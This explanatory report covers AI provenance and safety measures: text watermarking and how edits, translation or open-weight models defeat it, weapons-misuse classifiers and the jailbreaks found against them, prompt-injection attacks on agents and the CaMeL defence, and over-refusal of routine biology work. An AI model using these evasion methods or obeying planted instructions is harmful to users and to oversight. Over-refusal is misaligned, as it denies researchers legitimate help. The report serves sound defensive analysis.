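Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August, saying, "We're implementing watermarking to comply with the EU AI Act." It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. It says it will keep looking at other approaches, so the worldwide coverage may not be permanent.

In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. Customers who use the newer models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also get watermarked text. In six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are.

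OpenAI moved later. At the end of July 2026, its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described watermarks for images and audio, with text still to come. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a text watermark called textGrain. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, would start using it for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. For businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, it would be off by default, but they could switch it on anywhere in the world.

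It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the ChatGPT rollout by 2 December. In November, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described OpenAI as rolling out textGrain to Codex in the EU. The paper named Google and Anthropic as the other companies using text watermarks, both with versions of SynthID-Text.

It is also unclear whether Meta or the French developer Mistral had put a text watermark into a product by then. Both had taken some steps to mark images. Mistral's chatbot Le Chat was one of the systems in the 2025 study that attached signed metadata to its images.

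The law seems to have been decisive for OpenAI. The company had the technology by about 2022, began using it two months after the duty took effect, and made it the default only where the duty applies. OpenAI said in a note added to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it extended watermarking to text to comply with the Act. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company explained the regional limit as a chance to learn from real use. The limit also fits the commercial worry from 2023, because a rival outside the EU may still offer unmarked text.

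Anthropic took a greater commercial risk by watermarking text everywhere two months before OpenAI started. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions, which gives some support to OpenAI's old survey. But angry posts don't reliably show how many customers a company has lost.

### The dispute over writing quality

Some writers objected to the watermark on principle, although Anthropic had promised that it would not change the meaning, quality or readability of Claude's answers. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a tool should not give up any clarity to embed hidden clues about a text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

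The watermark can change which word appears in a particular sentence, as its critics say, but without it a random number would have made the choice. In the fruit example, the model writes "durian" about one time in 20 with or without the watermark, and it never writes a word that it could not otherwise have written. Replacing one source of chance with another therefore does not make the choice of words worse on average.

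A fixed key can still make the text less varied. With Aaronson's method, the same prompt produces the same answer every time, because the key determines every word choice. OpenAI designed textGrain to leave part of each choice to chance. Google's live test, which relied on thumbs-up ratings for millions of everyday questions, could have missed a small loss in quality that matters to a novelist.

Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, gave a more qualified defence of watermarking, saying that it reduces quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, citing Euractiv). The drafters discussed a threshold with major developers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

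Detection is also weak at around that length. OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

### Editing and false alarms

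The 17 percent in Rijo's headline shows how fragile the signal is. Someone with no technical skill can make the detector fail most of the time by changing a quarter of the words. Translating the text or asking another model to reword it weakens the signal even more. OpenAI acknowledged both weaknesses in its announcement.

A developer could make the watermark harder to remove by using only one preceding token to compute each number, because an edit would then damage fewer positions. But common word pairs such as "of the" would repeatedly produce the same numbers, so an unlucky key could give ordinary human writing a high score. Using four tokens reduces that problem but makes the watermark easier to remove.

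In some heavily edited text, textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analysed what happens as the number of tokens, n, grows. They assumed that the share of tokens still carrying a signal after editing shrinks in proportion to n^−p, and that the model's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its most likely token) shrinks in proportion to n^−q. They proved that even the best possible detector can find the basic form of textGrain only if p + q < 1/2. Li and colleagues had already shown that Aaronson's watermark is detectable if 2p + q < 1. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a simple watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, which shows that the difference comes from the particular way textGrain ties words to the key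 rather than from the randomness it preserves.

As a rough example, in 10,000 tokens of very predictable text, with q at 0.4, the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5 percent. Ignoring constant factors, Aaronson's watermark remains detectable in such text if about 6 percent of the tokens keep their signal, while textGrain needs about 40 percent. When the model has real choices throughout, q is zero and the two limits are the same. textGrain is therefore at a disadvantage mainly on text that was already hard to mark. OpenAI says that in its own tests textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods, which need not conflict with a result about very long texts.

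False alarms may be the more serious problem, because they can harm people who never used AI. Dao and colleagues tested watermark detectors on unmarked text with 1,000 different keys, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They set SynthID's detection threshold using ordinary web text. The detector met the target on other text from the same collection, but it wrongly flagged over a third of computer code samples on average. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 pieces of students' own code would get more than 3,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100 or so.

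textGrain was right on average, with a false-alarm rate close to 1 percent across all the keys. The trouble is that a company may use one key for everything. Dao and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which nine keys out of ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 percent of it. The average is 1 percent, but that is no comfort to people whose work meets the tenth key. In their tests, some textGrain keys produced more than twice the promised rate of false alarms on several kinds of text.

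They recommend requiring much stronger evidence before calling a text AI-generated. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1 percent, including the risk of having drawn a bad key, a company would set the detector's nominal false-alarm rate at 0.0025 percent. At that setting, no textGrain key had a false-alarm rate above 1.5 percent, and the detector still found 99.9 percent of watermarked passages 1,000 tokens long, though it would miss more short passages. The remedy doesn't work for SynthID's detector, which depends on how closely its sample texts resemble the text being tested.

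Neither Google nor OpenAI has published every detail of the detector it uses. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from a technical report and assumed that Google uses the main version in its *Nature* paper. The companies' own detectors may therefore perform better. Even so, the 69 percent of ChatGPT users who expected false accusations in 2023 had some reason to.

A correct result can also mislead. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every word and the essay carries a full watermark. If Claude only corrects the grammar of an English essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. The watermark measures how many of the words the model chose, not who had the ideas. A teacher who treats it as proof of cheating would be harder on the translated essay than on one where a chatbot supplied the argument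 and a student rewrote it.

People who want to avoid the watermark can use an open-weight model. The software that picks each token usually adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model controls that software. The AI Act puts no duties on end users, so it does little about someone who switches off the watermark on a home computer. GaussMark, a research method, makes the watermark harder to disable by building it into the model's parameters. The developer adds a small random change to part of the model, and that change serves as the key.

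### Who can check for a watermark

A watermark helps a reader only if someone can check for it. In early December, Anthropic's text detector was in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, along with some business customers. OpenAI's was open only to researchers and expert organisations that had applied and been approved. OpenAI said it was keeping the detector off the public web because it could raise false alarms and miss watermarks. A public detector would also let people keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the watermark.

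Each company's detector recognises only text marked with that company's key, so a newspaper checking a suspicious letter may need access to several detectors. Negative results from all of them would not show that a person wrote the letter. Access to detectors may widen under the EU code. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* reported that the code's second draft called for free detection tools, and the blogger Goedecke reads the code as eventually requiring developers to offer detection to everyone in the EU.

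California already requires free public detection tools for AI-generated images, video and audio, but not for text. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duty for new systems, and applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must also embed a hidden disclosure and give users the option of a visible label.

China moved earlier and relies more on labels that people can see. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* noted that China had already taken steps to ban unmarked AI images by 2023. China's broader rules, in force since September 2025, require chatbots and writing tools to put a visible notice on the text they produce and a machine-readable label in the metadata of files. Online platforms must look for those labels and warn their users. A visible notice doesn't require a detector, which could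 mistake human writing for AI text, but anyone who copies the text can leave the notice out.

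## Classifiers against weapons misuse: adopted as the cost fell

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. People keep finding jailbreaks, wordings that get the model to answer anyway, so several developers add classifiers, separate models that check each conversation and block the dangerous ones. Unlike a text watermark, a classifier can take a lot of computing power, and it annoys customers when it blocks a harmless request. Anthropic added classifiers to its products in May 2025, when no law required them and they were still fairly expensive. By January 2026 its researchers had cut the computing cost by more than 95 percent.

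### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic's staff begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for chemical weapons. The classifier should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but block help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed topics, it would block too much ordinary chemistry.

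A language model with no refusal training then writes questions and answers that fit each rule. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent new attacks. They mix in harmless conversations and train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's message. The other estimated, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer partway if the score passed a threshold. Users could therefore still watch the answer appear as the model wrote it. The company chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

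### The first version

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, strategies that each work on most questions in a field. Someone without training would need detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a trick that works only once is less dangerous. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

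The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions. The researchers then trained a less strict system and tested it with automated attacks. It stopped over 95 percent of them, while the model's own training stopped 14 percent. The system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The 3,000 hours and the 23.7 percent therefore come from different systems, and the first result doesn't show how well the second system would withstand determined attackers. Later tests had worse results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in a two-classifier system over 695,000 attempts. A weakness counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight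 questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

### What cut the cost

Some of these attacks split a request into harmless-looking pieces. Others made the model disguise its answer to get past a classifier that checked the answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the question and answer together. This halved the rate of serious weaknesses but cost 50 percent more to run.

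They then split the work into two stages. A small classifier checked everything and passed about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4. A more efficient version of the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself, so ordinary engineering saved more than the two-stage design.

The small classifier still accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost, because it had to process every conversation. In the final system, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far, and the software normally discards them after use. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The software averages this score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger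 an alarm.

A probe takes little compute because it reuses computations the model has already performed. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

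The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the software combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The combination performs better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The saving comes from removing the small classifier, which leaves 23 percent of the cost, and from escalating 5.5 percent of traffic instead of 10, which lowers that to about 13 percent, or one eighth.

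The table applies the relative costs of the four designs to an invented company that spends $100 million a year running its model, assuming the two-classifier design adds 23.7 percent.

| Design | Added cost per year | Refusals per million requests | Serious weaknesses per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | $23.7 million | 730 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that sees question and answer | $35.6 million | 380 | 8.9 |
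| Small classifier, then large | $6.6 million | 360 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | $0.8 million | 500 | 5.1 |

The last design saves the company almost $23 million a year compared with the first. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent, but that figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

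Anthropic also describes an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, or from 3,800 to 500 per million. But Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073 percent, or 730 per million, for their own version of the two-classifier design, so most of the improvement seems to have come from retraining or retuning that older design. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, a small drawback given how much less computing it uses.

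The mistaken refusals also mostly affect a few people. If one request in 100 concerns biology or chemistry, and all the mistaken refusals are among those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 percent becomes 5 percent for students and scientists in these fields.

The evidence on security is good but weaker than the table suggests. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the previous design's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be luck. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the previous design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

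The refusal rate comes from a month-long test that ended on 1 January 2026. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in "shadow" mode, which normally means a filter scores conversations without blocking them.

### Why Anthropic acted without a law

Weighing the classifiers' costs against Anthropic's own share of the harm does not easily explain why the company installed them. A biological weapon could do enormous damage, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only a tiny part of that damage. Customers also have little reason to pay for a filter that guards against misuse by other customers.

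Anthropic's safety policy is a better explanation. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it lists among its voluntary commitments. The policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that a model needed those safeguards. Sharma and colleagues describe their research as part of the company's commitments under the policy, so work on the filter was under way before a product needed it.

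A company with a policy like this will not release a model without a filter, so it compares the cost of the filter with the revenue from the whole model. Adding 23.7 percent to the computing bill can then be worthwhile, which would explain why Anthropic didn't wait for the cheaper version.

A company can still rewrite a voluntary policy, though some laws now hold developers to their own safety plans. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the company had narrowed its definition of the threshold for new biological weapons. The blogger expects AI companies to adjust or get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless.

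Adoption was also easier because the researchers worked for the company that sold the product. A probe needs a model's activations, which outsiders normally can't get from a closed model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic suggested probes as a first stage that took little compute, but warned that the probes needed more testing against attackers who adapt. By December the company was trying the idea on live traffic from Claude's users, which a university team that published the same idea could not have done.

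Managers could also assign more people to safeguards. In the month before launching Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

### A stronger model with a stricter filter

Over-refusal remained a problem even as computing became cheaper. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the classifier detected a biology question, the system sent it to Opus 5, a less capable model. This was milder than a refusal, but customers who had chosen Fable 5 for biology still didn't get its answers to those questions.

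Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It accepted many false alarms in one field so that it could sell the model for everything else without that delay.

Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the new version reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85 percent. Users could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers still couldn't use the model for much of their work. Anthropic has also introduced a programme that lets verified life scientists use some of its models with looser filters.

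Blocking legitimate users can itself cause harm. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### The traffic that the filters missed

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, for contractors who rated and tested its models. Constantin (2026) reports this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's risk report. About 50,000 people had this access. A software setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Outside firms vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker.

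Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. These findings are reassuring, but the gap had lasted almost a year, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

A similar fault appeared in the 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. The classifier was not at fault in either case, so a more accurate one would not have helped. Anyone checking whether a company has adopted a filter would also have to check which traffic passes through it.

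### What other developers run

OpenAI uses a two-stage filter for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a more expensive one examines those that do. OpenAI turned on its safeguards for a reason similar to Anthropic's. It activated them under its internal safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5 in 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models in the same high-risk category.

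Filters of the same general type can differ greatly in strictness. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's flagship refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. The best systems refused over 90 percent of the high-risk prompts.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but to detect cyberattacks rather than weapons misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds. If the probe's score is very low, the request passes, and if it is very high, the system treats the request as an attack. A language model judges only the cases in between, which are fewer than one in ten. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

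Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, where a few harmful lines can have little effect on the average score. They reduced this problem by using the score of the highest-scoring part of the text instead. Their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their approach.

Extending a cyber probe to biology would require separate training data, policies and tests, which *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves to future work. The probe it describes also works with only one model. Google has a separate safeguard for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that in 2026 Google added a filter for software that connects to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent, and the model answered permitted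 prompts as often as before.

A study by the biology company LatchBio, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, is more critical. Systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific tasks more often than risky tasks written to avoid obvious warning words. Models that refused many of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards react to surface wording. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is stronger evidence for this than the correlation, which would also appear if some developers set every threshold cautiously.

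It is less clear which developers lack such a filter, because few publish enough to tell. Mistral released a safety classifier called Shieldstral without reporting how well it handles major biosecurity tasks, according to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

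## Defences against prompt injection: strong protection at a price in usefulness

An AI agent that reads email or browses the web may obey instructions that strangers have put in the text, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The email contains a line saying that reminders should go to a different address, and the assistant sends the reminder there. The same trick can do more harm by making an agent forward private files or pay a false bill.

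Prompt injection works because software joins the user's request and outside text, such as an email, into one stream of tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody has a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream without also following those in the other. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, or filter the text first, but both methods sometimes fail. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a defence that limits what an attacker can do even when the model follows planted instructions. It stops nearly all attacks in standard tests, but agents using it complete far fewer of their users' tasks.

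### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has the second model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The second model reads the email but can't use tools. It can only return a value, which here must have the form of an email address. Because the program is complete before any model reads the email, a planted instruction can't add a step such as forwarding the whole inbox.

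An attacker can still corrupt a value the program uses. If the email tricks the reading model into returning the wrong address, a correct program sends the reminder to the wrong person. Google DeepMind added data tracking to address this. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out each line, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits its labels. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. The policy for sending email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. Bob's address came from an email, so the system would block the message or ask the user to approve it.

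CaMeL doesn't need to recognise attacks, unlike the earlier defences that Willison had criticised for adding more AI to catch attacks on AI. He argues that a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Researchers combine these tasks with planted instructions to make hundreds of attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce the published results for CaMeL, so they used its developers' figures.

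| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Filter that rewrites what tools return | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. This nearly triples the cost of running the model, whereas Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers add about 1 percent to it.

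A rough calculation shows when CaMeL's protection is worth the lost usefulness. Suppose one task in 1,000 encounters an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, CaMeL completes about 294 fewer tasks and prevents 0.58 successful attacks on average. Even ignoring the extra tokens, it is worthwhile only if the damage from one successful attack is at least the value of about 500 completed tasks. If one task in 100 encounters an attack, the threshold falls to about 50 tasks. A successful attack on an assistant that sends reminders probably wouldn't do that much damage, but one on an agent with access to a company's bank account easily could.

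The drop in completed tasks varies a lot with the model and the set-up. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that completion fell from 77 to 53 percent with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system, though CaMeL ran through an adapter that may have reduced its total.

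Much of the loss in usefulness comes from CaMeL's policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 attempts with the checks off and 18 with them on. Some tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for instance by paying a bill, and a strict policy won't let data from an untrusted file decide where money goes. Across the two models tested, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. On these figures, separating CaMeL's two internal models provides most of the protection. The checks stop the last 1 percent of attacks but reduce the number of completed tasks by almost half. However, in two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include. An attacker who knew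 that the checks were off would concentrate instead on corrupting the values used in actions that the task does include.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's own request as safe, but Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that someone can trick a user into pasting in a harmful one. CaMeL also doesn't check whether an answer is true, so an instruction planted in a web page can still distort a summary of that page, and the user may act on the distorted summary.

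Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line that changes the variable runs, but a skipped line can also reveal a secret. For example, if a program changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low, anyone who sees the variable unchanged can tell that the balance is high, yet the variable is still labelled public.

They built an alternative on a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its data tracking is sound. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking attempts, twice the share that CaMeL completed. It can complete some of these tasks only because the planning model may approve particular uses of untrusted data before seeing any. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file asked for, and the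 attacker had replaced the file. The data tracking records where a bill came from, so it could not show that the bill was fake.

CaMeL's protection also breaks down when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent in the coordinator's request. The third agent treated the request as its user's and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, but this lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3 percentage points on a test of industrial maintenance work.

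On the same test, adding CaMeL to each agent had already lowered scores by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so the drop may keep shrinking. These experiments had no policy checks, and a company that needed them would see a larger drop.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice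 to steer the agent down a branch written for a harmless purpose.

CaMeL may run a long plan before a policy blocks it at the last step. Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), reduces this wasted work by mapping all the paths the plan could take and checking them before anything runs. If one path breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer without the required approval, the software describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The check is cautious about loops, so it rejects some safe plans.

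### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences have done much worse against attacks designed to beat them. The filter in the table equalled CaMeL's score of zero and completed more tasks, but it is itself a language model, so a cleverly worded instruction might get past it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude from their result that a simple filter can get a perfect score because the attacks in such tests are too weak.

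CaMeL should hold up better, since rewording an instruction doesn't give the reading model any tools. *AutoDojo* offers some support for this. The new attacks its software generates succeeded against CaMeL no more often than the fixed ones, at most 1.8 percent of the time on three models. But the new attacks weren't always stronger. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, they succeeded 52 percent of the time and the fixed attacks 59 percent.

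Newer models make AgentDojo even less informative as a test. In the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Yet participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. If a law required agents to pass AgentDojo, a company could comply with a model that persistent attackers can still fool.

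A good result in a paper is therefore weak evidence for a mandate. Before requiring a defence, a regulator would want independent attackers who know how it works to try to break it in a real product, and would want to know how many ordinary tasks it blocks. A 2025 law requiring CaMeL would have made products much less useful, and companies could have complied while leaving teams of agents open to the attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues published in 2026.

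### What companies use instead

Companies mostly combine restricted permissions, requests for approval, and filters. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in an isolated environment, with internet access off by default and file changes limited to its working folder. Anthropic describes a similar setup for Claude Code and argues that limits on files and on internet access must be used together. An agent with free internet access can send out any file it can read, and one that can change system files may be able to remove its other limits.

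Such limits can't separate proper uses of a permitted tool from improper ones. Tallam and Miller note that if an agent is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message.

For actions like these, companies often rely on the user. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let a business require approval of an action or hand it to a person who can change the details before it runs. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, have both warned the US government that users approve such requests without looking. Anthropic's own data are a little more encouraging, because they show that experienced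 users interrupt the agent more often, although they also approve more actions automatically.

A company can add a filter to an existing agent without changing how the agent plans. Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, uses one to monitor what goes into and comes out of its customers' agents in real time.

### Why separation is rare

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 agent products used trust labelling, which is close to CaMeL's labels. The main reason is probably that agents complete fewer tasks with defences like CaMeL. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent fixed its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a hotel full can look for another, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its original plan covered that case.

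The engineering is also substantial. A company needs the special interpreter, a policy for every tool, and an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planner has to write code for data it will never see. A large company may have hundreds of tools and has to keep all their policies up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, estimate that reading ten emails through the second model could add more than ten seconds, too long for a customer-service chatbot. Foerster and colleagues compare the effort of making their version useful to that of building a whole agent framework.

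Many users also want an agent they can tell to "deal with this email". The planner can't write a program for that request without reading the email, and the instructions the user wants followed come through the email, just as an attacker's would. A design that reliably blocks the attacker's instructions will also prevent the agent from doing some of the tasks that make it attractive.

Harm falling on outsiders is a weaker explanation for unused defences here than it is for weapons misuse, because the person whose files leak is often the customer. Companies are more likely to be put off by the lost usefulness than to be indifferent to the harm. Separating trusted from untrusted data might become more attractive if it let the agent work with fewer interruptions, since an action that depends only on trusted data doesn't need the user's approval.

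### Standards that nobody has to follow

The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 also published ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They recommend that an agent have only the permissions its current task needs, that developers keep testing agents with new attacks, and that people approve risky or irreversible actions. They call their findings exploratory, and the principles have no legal force.

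Governments have published similar advice. In its framework for agents, Singapore advises companies to require human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. China's industry ministry has advised people who run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, not to give it administrator rights, and a Chinese standards committee is drafting a basic safety specification for agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in 2026 and asked companies for information about agent security. From its work on testing for hijacked agents, the institute concluded that the tests must keep changing, because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones.

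None of this creates a legal duty. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, but an ordinary email assistant normally isn't classed as high-risk. Even if governments made the advice binding, it would mostly require permission limits and approval steps that leading products already have. It would do more to improve weaker products than to bring separation by design into use.

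## Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can add filters, such as classifiers meant to block weapons misuse. These filters don't help once people can download the model's trained parameters, or weights, because a filter is a separate program that whoever runs the model can leave out. Refusal training changes the weights, but people can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

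The developer of an open-weight model also can't undo its release. If it discovers a danger, it can only correct the next version, because the old one is already on other people's computers. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the model before anyone downloads it. By contrast, when Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter after launch, the new filter applied to everyone who used the model.

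### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In training-data filtering, the developer searches that collection for dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more infectious, and removes it before training starts. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training tries to make later fine-tuning less able to restore what the developer wanted to suppress.

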